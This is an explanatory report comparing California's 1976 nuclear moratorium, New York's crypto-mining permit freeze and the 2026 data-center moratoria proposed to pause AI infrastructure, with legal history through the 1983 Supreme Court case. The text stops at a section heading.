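# What State Moratoria on Nuclear Plants and Crypto Mining Reveal About Pausing AI Infrastructure

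## What is a moratorium on infrastructure, and what must be written into one?

A moratorium on infrastructure is a legal halt to approving or building a class of projects, meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met. U.S. towns and counties often adopt them, usually to gain a few months to rewrite a zoning code. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted at least 222 across 30 states as of April 2026, covering data centers, solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, and more than half were less than a year old. Statewide halts are much rarer. California has barred new nuclear plants since 1976. New York froze certain air permits for power plants that supply cryptocurrency mining from November 2022 to November 2024. In July 2026 it became the first state to freeze state environmental permits for large data centers, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence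 (AI). A bill before Congress would freeze data center construction nationwide.

People who want to slow AI down and people who want to keep their electricity bills down are now both asking for a freeze on data centers. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its findings quote the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Sanders's office described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The stated reason for New York's July 2026 order is that ordinary customers should not pay for the grid upgrades that very large users need, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *New York Just Pressed Pause on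 Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Many politicians worry about both the energy data centers use and the AI they run. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium in November 2026. He had already cosponsored a bill to make data centers bring their own power, and had pressed witnesses at a Senate hearing on who is liable "when AI goes rogue", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). At a press conference for the federal bill on November 17, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices and a strained grid, while Representative Jim McGovern said the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", as the Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). The bill would lift the freeze only after Congress guarantees, among many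 other things, that federal officials review AI products before release and that new data centers do not raise consumers' bills.

The data center freezes are months old. The nuclear and mining laws are useful for comparison because they are old enough to have a record of what such a law stops and what it misses.

### Bans, denials, delays and lost subsidies

Bommarito, who writes partly for county attorneys, uses a stricter definition. For him, a moratorium must be temporary, accompany active planning, and address concerns that the government has identified. A halt that lacks any of these is a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. California's nuclear law fits this definition badly. It has no end date, and it lifts only if the federal government approves a way to dispose of nuclear waste, which California cannot bring about through planning. The California Energy Commission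 nevertheless calls the law a moratorium in *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The looser usage is more convenient here because it covers every halt that specifies what would end it.

A permanent ban contains no such provision and lasts until legislators repeal it. A moratorium can become a permanent ban. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

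Under a moratorium, an agency does not rule on applications, however good they are. When an agency denies a permit, it has reviewed one project against the rules and refused it, and the developer can appeal or come back with a better design.

Projects also stall without a law stopping them. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) reported that the plan for a 300-megawatt data center in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was on hold in June 2026 because New York's grid operator had a backlog. Bommarito notes that when officials leave applications undecided indefinitely, the effect may be the same as a moratorium's, but the government lacks the legal defenses that come with formally adopting one.

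Withdrawing a subsidy also differs from a moratorium, because it makes a project more expensive but not illegal. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's order freezes permits, and she plans to take up tax incentives separately with the legislature in its 2027 session, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

### Which government may impose one

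States can impose moratoria because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general authority and must rely on the powers the Constitution lists, such as the power over interstate commerce. States delegate parts of the police power, mostly zoning, to counties and towns, and they can take it back. Bommarito found that Pennsylvania and Virginia allow no local moratoria. In 2025, West Virginia barred its counties and cities from applying local laws to data centers.

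Federal law limits what a state moratorium can cover. Under a rule known as preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or that enters a field reserved to the federal government. In energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and regulates radiation safety, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. The states keep authority over what households pay, whether a new plant is needed, and where it may be built. A state that wants to stop a reactor therefore has to rely on grounds such as cost or land use, because federal law would preempt a state rule about radiation hazards. Data centers have no comparable federal licensing system, though Congress could create one.

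### Megawatts, mining and compute

A watt measures how fast something uses or produces electricity, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. Each of the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, can produce a little under 1,100 MW. New York's order covers data centers that can draw 50 MW or more, so the smallest of them would take about a twentieth of one reactor's output. A data center of that size typically has a floor area of 150,000 square feet or more, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Developers often propose much larger ones. One project near Massena, in northern New York, would draw 635 MW, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

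Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a user generates and consumes on its own side of the utility's meter instead of buying it from the public grid. For example, a company might buy a gas-fired plant and connect its computers directly to it. The company would need an air permit for the plant, but it might need nothing new from the grid.

That arrangement has suited some cryptocurrency miners. Proof-of-work mining means earning cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin, by competing to solve computing puzzles. Each miner's machines guess repeatedly at the answer, and whoever finds it first adds the next block of transactions to a shared ledger and collects new coins. No shortcut exists, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the total hash rate, the number of guesses all miners make per second. When more machines join, the software makes the puzzle harder so that blocks keep arriving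 at about the same pace. The miners as a group then use more electricity to earn the same number of coins. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021) includes this feature in its definition of the activity, describing a competition in which rising complexity increases each competitor's energy use.

AI data centers also turn electricity into arithmetic, but they use it to train AI models and run them for users. Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a program until it performs well. Compute is the amount of computing work that either job takes. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and they measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

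If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 50 MW data center could power about 33,000 chips. Running at full speed for 100 days, they would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips that did twice the work on the same power would double that total. A limit in megawatts therefore limits compute only loosely, and allows more compute as chips become more efficient. Some proposals for slowing AI, called compute-based pauses, limit compute directly or limit the supply of chips, rather than restricting buildings. They often use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies.

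### The five terms

The drafters of a moratorium must decide what it covers and above what size, which official act it freezes, what it exempts, what ends it, and who enforces it. Many drafters leave gaps. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed in detail, 59% never define the use they regulate and 77% contain no exemptions.

Legislators disagree on how large a data center must be for a moratorium to cover it. Of the 14 state proposals the Rockefeller Institute listed in June 2026, Virginia's starts at 1 MW, those of Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin start at 100 MW, and four name no size. The term "hyperscale" is also used inconsistently. The Rockefeller Institute defines it as at least 5,000 servers, while Davis Wright Tremaine says it typically means more than 100 MW. The federal bill covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves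 undefined. It also covers any site above 20 MW that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that uses liquid cooling, since densely packed AI chips run hot. New York's mining law had no size threshold and applied to plants that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied miners directly, behind the meter.

Which official approval a moratorium withholds matters as much as its size threshold, because a project that doesn't need that approval isn't covered. California's statute, as given in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), withholds land-use permission and the state Energy Commission certificate that a power plant needs. New York's mining law withheld air permits. The state's 2026 order withholds the Department of Environmental Conservation's discretionary permits, which depend on an official's judgment and deal with matters such as wetlands, air and water. Local approvals continue,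 so even a very large data center may be able to go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the department, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. A state could instead freeze grid connections, which would cover data centers that need no environmental permit but not those that run wholly on behind-the-meter power. The federal bill freezes construction and upgrading directly, rather than permits.

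Exemptions mostly concern projects that are already under way. Grandfathering spares facilities or applications that existed before the moratorium took effect. California's law names the reactors it exempts, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. Under New York's order, an application proceeds under the old rules if the department had marked it complete before July 14, 2026. A developer may also hold a vested right, a legal right to finish a project under the old rules, which usually comes from a valid permit and substantial spending. A companion section of the California law, on plants that need reprocessed fuel, expressly exempts holders of a vested right (FindLaw, 2025). The federal bill has no exemption for existing or half-finished sites. The lack of an exemption can keep a moratorium from becoming law. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed one in April 2026 and said she would have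 signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay.

The ending condition is the date, event, finding or vote that lifts the halt. The simplest is a sunset, a date after which the moratorium lapses unless legislators renew it. New York's mining law had a two-year sunset. New York's 2026 order runs until the state's Department of Public Service completes a generic environmental impact statement, a review that covers a whole class of projects. Hochul has spoken of about a year, but the order sets no deadline. California's nuclear moratorium lasts until its Energy Commission makes a finding about federal action on nuclear waste. The moratorium in the federal bill would last until new laws meet a list of demands and expressly end it. Some drafters add a fallback date to an event. The Virginia proposal, for example, would last until the grid had met every connection request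 or until July 2028.

A moratorium on permits is easy to enforce because the agency stops issuing them, and a developer who builds anyway breaks existing laws. A moratorium on construction requires someone to check that building has stopped. The federal bill gives that job to the Secretary of Energy, who could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine.

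The table gives the five terms for the main cases as of early December 2026. It omits a separate New York bill with a 20 MW threshold, which passed the legislature in June but had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2, according to Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

| Measure | Covers | Freezes | Exempts | Ends | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
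| California law, 1976 | New nuclear fission plants of any size | Land use and state certification | Four named reactors | When the state finds that a federally approved means of waste disposal exists, subject to legislative review | California Energy Commission |
| New York mining law, 2022 | Carbon-fueled plants that power proof-of-work mining behind the meter, any size | New air permits, and renewals that would increase mining's power use | Applications from before the law took effect | After two years (lapsed November 2024) | Department of Environmental Conservation |
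| New York order, 2026 | Data centers that can draw 50 MW or more | Discretionary state environmental permits | Complete applications; sites mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research | When the state completes its generic environmental impact statement | Department of Environmental Conservation |
| Federal bill, 2026 (not enacted) | Sites doing AI work at scale, or above 20 MW with high-power racks or liquid cooling | Construction and upgrading | Nothing | When new laws meet its conditions and expressly lift it | Secretary of Energy |

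## What did California's 1976 nuclear law require, and did it stop reactors?

California's moratorium began as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, a 1976 ballot measure that could have shut every nuclear plant in the state within about a decade. Six days before the vote, the legislature enacted three bills that spared existing plants and put conditions on future ones. Voters rejected the proposition, and two of the three bills became the moratorium that still stands.

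### Proposition 15 and the bills that competed with it

Proposition 15 was an initiative, a law that citizens draft and put on the ballot by collecting signatures. The federal Price-Anderson Act capped total compensation for victims of a nuclear accident at $560 million. According to the official ballot summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, the measure would have barred new plants after one year, and held existing ones to 60% of their licensed power, unless that cap was removed and victims were assured of full compensation. After five years, existing plants would also have had to cut their output by 10% a year unless two thirds of the legislature confirmed that their safety systems and waste storage worked. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), a law journal account from that summer, calculated that the measure, fully applied, would have ended nuclear power in California by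 June 1987.

Supporters called these requirements safety rules, while opponents called them a disguised ban. The utilities and reactor manufacturers opposing them had $7 million to campaign with, compared with supporters' $1 million.

The three bills, AB 2820, AB 2821 and AB 2822, offered voters a middle option. Most utilities supported them, hoping to defeat Proposition 15, according to the archive guide to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had two reactors under construction at Diablo Canyon, and Southern California Edison had two more at San Onofre. The bills exempted all four, while the proposition might have closed them soon after they opened.

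On June 8, voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5% to 32.5% (4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430). *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* suggested that the bills may have persuaded many undecided voters that the harsher measure was premature. In *California's Proposition 15*, PG&E credited the defeat to a campaign about higher costs and lost jobs, and thought voters had found the initiative too drastic. Given the 35-point gap, the measure would probably have failed even without the bills.

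The law journal also noted that reprocessing of nuclear fuel was still years from operation. A law that made new plants wait for it could therefore halt nuclear expansion in the state, as some of the initiative's supporters had wanted. The utilities may have underrated this possibility.

### What the three sections require

Reactor operators replace uranium fuel rods after a few years, but the spent rods remain dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. A country can bury them or reprocess them, which means separating the still usable uranium and plutonium from the rest. In 1976 the federal government had promised to choose between these options but had not yet done so. That year California's legislature added three sections to the state's Public Resources Code, each of which made new plants wait until a condition was met. The state Energy Commission, which a 1974 law had created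 to decide where power plants could go, was in charge.

The California Legislature's *Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.1* covers only nuclear plants that require fuel reprocessing. The Energy Commission may not certify such a plant until it finds that the responsible federal agency has identified and approved a technology for building and running reprocessing plants, and that the technology exists. Under a separate paragraph, which the Commission applies plant by plant, enough capacity to reprocess or store a plant's spent fuel must be in operation by the time the plant needs it. There must also be enough storage elsewhere to leave room on site, at all times, for the reactor's entire core, in case the operators have to unload it at once.

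Section 25524.2 deals with waste disposal and, unlike its companion, covers every new fission plant. It requires the Commission to find that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for disposing of high-level nuclear waste, and that the United States has approved it through its authorized agency. The section defines disposal as "permanent and terminal", so storing spent fuel in steel and concrete casks beside a reactor does not count, however safe the casks are. According to the text that LegalFix reproduces, an approved and demonstrated method would be enough, even if the disposal site were not yet open when the Commission made its finding.

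Under both sections, a favorable finding does not lift the moratorium at once. The Commission sends the finding and its reasons to the legislature, which has 100 legislative days (days in session) to respond. During that time, either house can reject the finding by a simple majority. The resolution must give reasons and, as far as possible, tell the Commission how to correct the finding. If the Commission reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion, another 100 legislative days begin, during which only a statute passed by both houses can overturn the finding.

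The waste section exempts only the four reactors then under construction at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. For any other reactor, the Commission must keep accepting and processing applications, and other agencies may grant their own permits, but the Commission cannot issue its certificate and nobody may begin installing permanent structures. A developer can therefore spend years and a lot of money on an application that the Commission cannot approve.

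Section 25524.3 ordered the California Energy Commission to study whether the state should require reactors to be built underground or covered with soil, and whether either was necessary, effective and affordable, according to the Commission's *Proposed workplan for compliance with AB 2821*. *Conceptual design and estimated cost of nuclear power plants in mined caverns* explains that the engineers considered two designs, one that covered the reactor and its main radioactive structures with soil and one that put them in caverns cut into solid rock. The section would have delayed only plants whose first formal filing the Commission accepted after January 1, 1980, and only until the legislature had evaluated the study.

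### The Commission's 1978 decisions and the end of Sundesert

The 1976 legislation gave the Commission until January 1978 to decide whether it could make the findings on reprocessing and waste. Enright (1979), the federal trial judge in a lawsuit challenging the law, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*, summarized its decisions. On January 25, 1978, the Commission decided that the reprocessing test applied to no plants, because neither federal rules nor engineering required any plant to reprocess its fuel. It would examine storage capacity case by case, but it could not make the required finding on disposal because no federal agency had approved a technology. In September 1978 it addressed the remaining section by adopting a report concluding that rules on underground reactors were unnecessary.

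Of the three sections, only the one on waste disposal stopped anything, and the Commission expected that halt to be temporary. Enright quoted Laurence Tribe, a law professor who supported the California statutes, as writing that the Commission expected a disposal method no sooner than the mid-1980s, and that the wait might extend into the 1990s.

One proposed plant, Sundesert, was pending when the Commission reached its decision. San Diego Gas & Electric had been planning it since 1972 and had bought land near Blythe, in the desert close to the Colorado River. In February 1976, four months before the moratorium became law, the utility notified the Commission that it intended to build. It planned two 950 MW reactors, to open in 1985 and 1988, at a cost of about $3 billion. The utility held half of the project, and its partners included the state's Department of Water Resources, the Los Angeles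 Department of Water and Power, and the cities of Anaheim, Glendale, Pasadena and Riverside, according to San Diego State University.

The Commission had to keep processing applications, so it continued to review Sundesert. In December 1977 it gave the plant preliminary approval at half the proposed size, with numerous restrictions. A month later it made its waste decision, which prevented it from certifying the plant, and urged the legislature not to grant an exemption.

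San Diego Gas & Electric had been seeking an exemption for its Sundesert plant since mid-1977. *Statement in Support of the Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant* (1978), an unsigned paper written to back the exemption bill, argued that the vote on Proposition 15 had shown what Californians wanted, and that it was unjust to make San Diego's customers abandon a plant begun before the law existed. It also cited a new study by the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists, which had concluded that the remaining doubts about waste disposal were no reason to delay building reactors. The state Senate voted 21 to 10 for the exemption, but an Assembly committee rejected it, and the project ended.

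State senator Alfred Alquist, one of the two legislators for whom the Energy Commission's founding statute is named, then proposed a ballot initiative. *Nuclear Generation of Electric Power* (1978) would have exempted any nuclear project that the Commission had been notified of before December 30, 1976, from both that statute and the state's environmental review law. It failed to qualify for the ballot.

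Did the law kill Sundesert? The parties to the lawsuit disagreed. The state argued that the utility would have given up anyway, because it could not get the general rate increase it needed to pay for construction in progress. The plaintiffs accepted that money was part of the trouble, but pointed to a resolution of the company's own board, which listed the failure to win an exemption as one reason for suspending the project. Enright sided with the plaintiffs and found a "substantial likelihood" that Sundesert would have gone ahead without the law. He was deciding a narrow issue, though. An engineer named Robert Thornberry had lost his job when the project stopped, and the judge needed only a plausible link between the law and that loss for the case to proceed. He did not have to decide whether the utility would ever have finished the plant. (He went on to strike down the waste section, which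 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1983.)

The evidence suggests that the moratorium was one of two obstacles that were each enough to stop Sundesert in 1978, and that it ended the project that year. Whether Sundesert would have survived beyond 1978 with an exemption from the legislature depends on what was happening to reactors in the rest of the country.

### Why the waste condition is still unmet

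Federal law makes the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel and required it to begin accepting the fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose a single site for a permanent repository, deep under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy applied for a license in 2008 but tried to withdraw the application two years later, because the Obama administration opposed the site. Nevada opposed it too, and Congress has not provided enough money to finish the licensing work. The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 1757* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill to loosen the moratorium, also lists legal challenges, poor management, weak quality assurance and rising costs among the project's problems. Plant operators have kept their spent fuel at the reactor sites, and California electricity customers have paid billions of dollars toward the unbuilt repository.

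Neither the Energy Commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has ever found that a demonstrated technology exists for disposing of high-level waste. The United States permanently buries some nuclear waste in a salt formation in New Mexico, but that facility takes waste from the weapons program, not spent fuel from commercial plants.

A federal license for Yucca Mountain would have come close to meeting California's condition, because the statute requires an approved method, not a working site. Since 2010 the obstacle has been at least as much political as technical. In 1976 a legislator could reasonably have expected the condition to delay new plants by ten or fifteen years. James Gallagher, the Republican assemblyman who wrote the 2026 bill, says that policymakers then anticipated a near-term federal solution. The condition became close to a ban because the federal government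 never approved a method and the statute has no fallback date.

### Did the law stop reactors?

No company has built a reactor covered by California's moratorium, and none has proposed one since Sundesert. But nearly the same thing happened in states without a moratorium, so California's record doesn't by itself show that the law stopped reactors.

U.S. utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and four in 1975, so orders had collapsed before California's legislature acted in 1976. Utilities placed fewer than ten orders from 1976 to 1978 and then none for almost three decades. They also cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978.

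Utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly for economic reasons. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year through the 1960s and early 1970s, and utilities had planned their reactors assuming this would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to between 2% and 3% a year, and many of the planned plants were no longer needed. Reactors whose construction began between 1966 and 1977 also cost, on average, about three times their builders' first estimates, even before interest, and interest rates were rising steeply by the end of the 1970s. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted, though the accident is often blamed for the end of nuclear construction. It did lead to stricter rules and longer delays, which raised the cost of the plants still under construction and led to more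 cancellations.

If the legislature had exempted Sundesert in 1978, the project would have faced all of this with its financing already in doubt. No U.S. reactor ordered that late in the 1970s was ever completed. Sundesert's owners would probably have cancelled it a few years later, after spending far more on it.

The four reactors that California did exempt were well advanced by 1976, and their owners finished all of them. According to the California Energy Commission, San Onofre Units 2 and 3 entered service in 1983 and 1984, and Diablo Canyon's two units in 1985 and 1986. Because the law exempted them, the state's nuclear capacity more than quadrupled in the moratorium's first ten years, from about 1,350 MW at two working commercial reactors in late 1976 to about 5,660 MW at six.

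The law did not cause the later decline in nuclear power either. Sacramento's voters closed the Rancho Seco plant in 1989. The owners of San Onofre retired Unit 1 in 1992 to avoid $125 million in required modifications, and retired Units 2 and 3 in 2013 after new steam generators wore out early. The moratorium prevented anyone from replacing these plants with new reactors, but there is little evidence that anyone wanted to.

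The Assembly Committee on Natural Resources makes the same comparison across states. It names eleven other states that adopted conditions, moratoria or bans, many of them in response to the industry's economic and environmental problems in the 1970s. It points out that nuclear power did not thrive in the many states without such restrictions either, and that a plant in another western state could have served California's market. The committee has repeatedly blocked attempts to weaken the law, and its staff have reason to play down the law's effect, but the comparison still holds up. It also suggests that the restrictions were partly a response to the industry's troubles rather than their cause.

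The law is most likely to have mattered between 2007 and 2009, when gas prices were high and new federal subsidies were available. Companies applied for licenses to build more than two dozen reactors, none of them in California. A California utility might have applied too if the law had allowed it. But utilities have finished only two of those reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the expected cost.

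Some people on both sides of the current debate concede that the law may not be what stopped new reactors. Lambermont (2026), in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California*, a briefing that the free-market Independent Institute published to argue for repeal, says it is impossible to know whether anyone would have wanted to build a plant in the state without the moratorium. Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Bloomberg that no California utility or independent producer has had "the slightest interest" in more nuclear plants, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). His claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because a utility has little reason to show interest in something it cannot legally build. PG&E and San Diego Gas &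 Electric said they were still studying the bill to loosen the law.

Three effects can fairly be attributed to the law. It has barred the Energy Commission from certifying a new reactor since January 1978, it helped end Sundesert that year, and it shaped official planning. Lisa Calderon, a Democratic assemblywoman who wants the state to reconsider nuclear power, says state agencies left new reactors out of the scenarios in their 2021 plan for carbon-free electricity because of the moratorium. When planners exclude an option, they don't estimate its cost, so legislators have less reason to revisit it. A moratorium can sustain itself this way even when it isn't what stops companies from building.

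### Building in Arizona

California's utilities still got new nuclear power, from Arizona. Three reactors at Palo Verde, west of Phoenix, entered service between 1986 and 1988 with a combined capacity of about 3,900 MW. Southern California Edison owns 15.8% of the plant, the Southern California Public Power Authority, a joint agency of municipal utilities, owns 5.9%, and the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power owns 5.7%. Their combined 27.4% share is roughly 1,080 MW, about the output of one Diablo Canyon reactor and more than the Energy Commission would have allowed at Sundesert.

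This looks like leakage, the share of activity stopped in one place that reappears in another, but the dates only partly support that reading. Edison was already a partner when the NRC issued Palo Verde's construction permits in May 1976, days before California's bills became law, so the moratorium cannot explain its stake. The public utilities bought their shares in the early 1980s, after Sundesert had failed. Los Angeles had been a partner in Sundesert, as had Glendale, Pasadena and Riverside, which take power from Palo Verde through the joint agency. For these four, Palo Verde replaced the plant that California had refused to certify.

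But the new owners bought into reactors that an Arizona utility was already building, so their money did not add a reactor. Strictly speaking, California's law therefore shifted the ownership of some nuclear power and probably did not change the number of reactors in the West. Californians also used electricity from a plant that, like Diablo Canyon, has no permanent disposal site for its spent fuel. The 1976 law restricts reactor construction in California but does not stop Californians from buying nuclear power from other states.

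### Where the law stands in 2026

Diablo Canyon, the last of the exempt plants, is still running. PG&E agreed in 2016 to close its two units in 2024 and 2025. After blackouts, the legislature passed a law in 2022 that lets them run for up to five more years, to 2029 and 2030. The plant supplies just under 9% of the electricity generated in California. PG&E has also sought a 20-year renewal of its federal licenses, which would allow it to run the plant until 2045, but it needs new state legislation to operate the reactors beyond 2030. If Diablo Canyon closes on the present schedule, California will have no commercial reactors, and the moratorium will prevent anyone from building more.

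All but one of the attempts to change the law have ended in the Assembly's natural resources committee. Republican assemblyman Chuck DeVore failed there with a repeal bill in 2007, two more bills in 2008 and another in 2009. A 2023 bill to exempt small modular reactors (those of up to 300 MW) lost by seven votes to three, according to *Victory in Sacramento*, by the anti-nuclear advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap. A bill with the same exemption died without a hearing in 2025.

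Two more followed in 2026. Gallagher's AB 1757 would have exempted "microreactors", units of up to 20 MW that are built in a factory and shipped whole. It failed in the committee on April 6, with four votes for and nine against (PolicyRisk, *AB 1757*, 2026). The committee allowed him a second attempt, but the session ended without the bill passing. The committee's staff had warned that a portable reactor might fall outside both the Energy Commission's authority and local land-use rules, and that companies might use one to power a data center.

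Calderon's AB 2647 originally would have exempted all reactor designs the NRC had licensed since 2005 from the moratorium. Days before the committee met on April 20, she replaced the exemption with a request for a study, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). The Assembly approved the final version by 71 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026). The law leaves the moratorium in place but requires the Energy Commission to assess by January 1, 2028, whether new reactors could meet the state's needs at reasonable cost. It also lets state agencies include nuclear power in their long-term planning.

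The case for repeal rests mainly on electricity. State policy calls for carbon-free power by 2045, and supporters argue that solar and wind need backup from plants that can run at any hour. Demand from data centers strengthens the argument. Lambermont says that operators already store spent fuel safely at sites across the country, and cites an estimate by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, that the moratorium will cost California $12 billion in lost investment between 2020 and 2040. That estimate assumes companies would build the reactors if the law allowed it, which the record since 1976 puts in doubt. Construction unions also support repeal. Bloomberg reported that many of the companies developing new reactors are based in California. Erik Funkhouser, who runs the pro-nuclear Good Energy Collective, said there was some pressure because the state was attracting their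 investment but couldn't use their technology.

Opponents of repeal argue first that the waste problem is unsolved. In *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the Sierra Club, which campaigns to keep the law, Christie argues that the federal Atomic Energy Commission promised in the industry's early days that a disposal method would soon follow, so that construction could start at once. He says the 1976 law rightly put disposal first. New reactor designs do not solve this problem, since they also produce waste. He also objects to loosening state rules while the Trump administration is relaxing federal rules on reactor safety. Other opponents, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), argue that nobody can calculate a reactor's lifetime cost until the government settles on a disposal method.

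That last argument is the strongest reason for a condition tied to waste, because it would hold even if casks proved perfectly safe for a century. But the utilities, the state and their customers have lived with the same uncertainty at Diablo Canyon for forty years, and in 2022 the legislature chose to prolong it. Cavanagh's remark that nobody wants to build reactors weakens both sides' case. If he is right, repeal would produce no electricity, and the moratorium protects Californians from plants that nobody would have built.

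The 2028 assessment must cover the cost and security needs of storing spent fuel, both on site and over the long term. It must also recommend any changes to sections 25524.1 and 25524.2, so the agency that declined to make the waste finding in 1978 will have to advise the legislature on whether to keep requiring that finding.

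## Why did the Supreme Court let California's nuclear law stand?

Federal trial judges struck down California's waste condition in 1979, less than three years after it became law, and again in 1980. The Reagan administration urged the Supreme Court to strike it down too. On April 20, 1983, the Court upheld it without a dissent in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices accepted California's explanation that it was protecting electricity customers from a bad investment. Seven of the nine also wrote that a state may not stop reactors because it fears radiation.

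Congress can preempt state law by saying so outright or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to act, which lawyers call occupying the field. Even when Congress has not occupied the field, federal law preempts a state law if nobody could obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does not expressly forbid states to halt reactors, so California's opponents had to argue that Congress had occupied the field or that the state law conflicted with federal law.

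### The lower courts

Judge Enright ruled first, in March 1979, three weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island. California relied on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that lets states regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The state said its law was meant to spare Californians the cost of plants that might later have to close because there was nowhere to put their waste.

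Enright thought this would let states evade the Act whenever they liked. In 1971 a federal appeals court had struck down Minnesota's limits on radioactive discharges from reactors. On California's theory, he wrote, Minnesota could have saved those limits by calling them a way to reduce the future medical costs of cancer. He therefore judged the law by what it did rather than by its declared purpose. The NRC had decided to let companies build reactors before anyone had a permanent disposal method, and California had decided the opposite on a question he believed Congress had reserved to the NRC. He added that if all fifty states passed such a law, they would defeat Congress's policy of developing nuclear power.

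PG&E and Southern California Edison, whose own reactors the 1976 law had spared, brought a separate case and won it before Judge Real of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources* (1980). Real found that the law had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", and that the utilities would revive their plans if he struck down the waste and storage sections along with other provisions. These findings are weaker evidence than they look that the moratorium was holding back reactors, because the utilities had to show that the law harmed them in order to sue. They later told the Supreme Court that they would not try again in California unless the courts also threw out most of the state's system for certifying power plants.

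In October 1981 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reversed both judges in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. It ruled that Thornberry, the Sundesert engineer, had no right to sue, because he had not clearly shown that he lost his job because of the law, and winning might not have restored it. The utilities could sue, but they lost on the merits. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act does not displace state laws enacted for purposes other than radiation protection, and that the moratorium was such a law. It based its argument on a comparison with Proposition 15, an initiative that would have made California judge whether a disposal method was safe. The 1976 law left that judgment to the federal government and required only that an approved method exist.

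### Which parts the Court could decide

Federal courts don't decide a dispute until it is "ripe", meaning a law has had, or will certainly have, a concrete effect on the people challenging it. To judge ripeness, they ask whether the issue is fit for a judge to decide yet and how much hardship a delay would cause.

The Supreme Court found the challenge to the waste section ripe for review for two reasons. Preemption was mainly a legal question, so the justices did not need to know exactly what California would accept as a demonstrated disposal technology. Waiting would also have been expensive. Planning and building a reactor took 12 to 14 years, and PG&E had spent at least $10 million on one proposal before it notified the Energy Commission. Without a ruling, a utility would have had to risk millions more in the hope that the law would be struck down before its plant came up for certification.

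The justices declined to rule on the requirement that each plant have enough interim storage for its spent fuel. Because it applies plant by plant, nobody could know whether the Commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. The uncertainty also wouldn't change what utilities did, since the waste section already blocked them with a blanket halt. Both conditions came from the same package of bills, but only the blanket halt could be challenged immediately. A state that wants to keep a condition out of court for as long as possible therefore has some reason to apply it case by case, though such a condition also stops fewer projects.

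### Had California entered the field of radiation safety?

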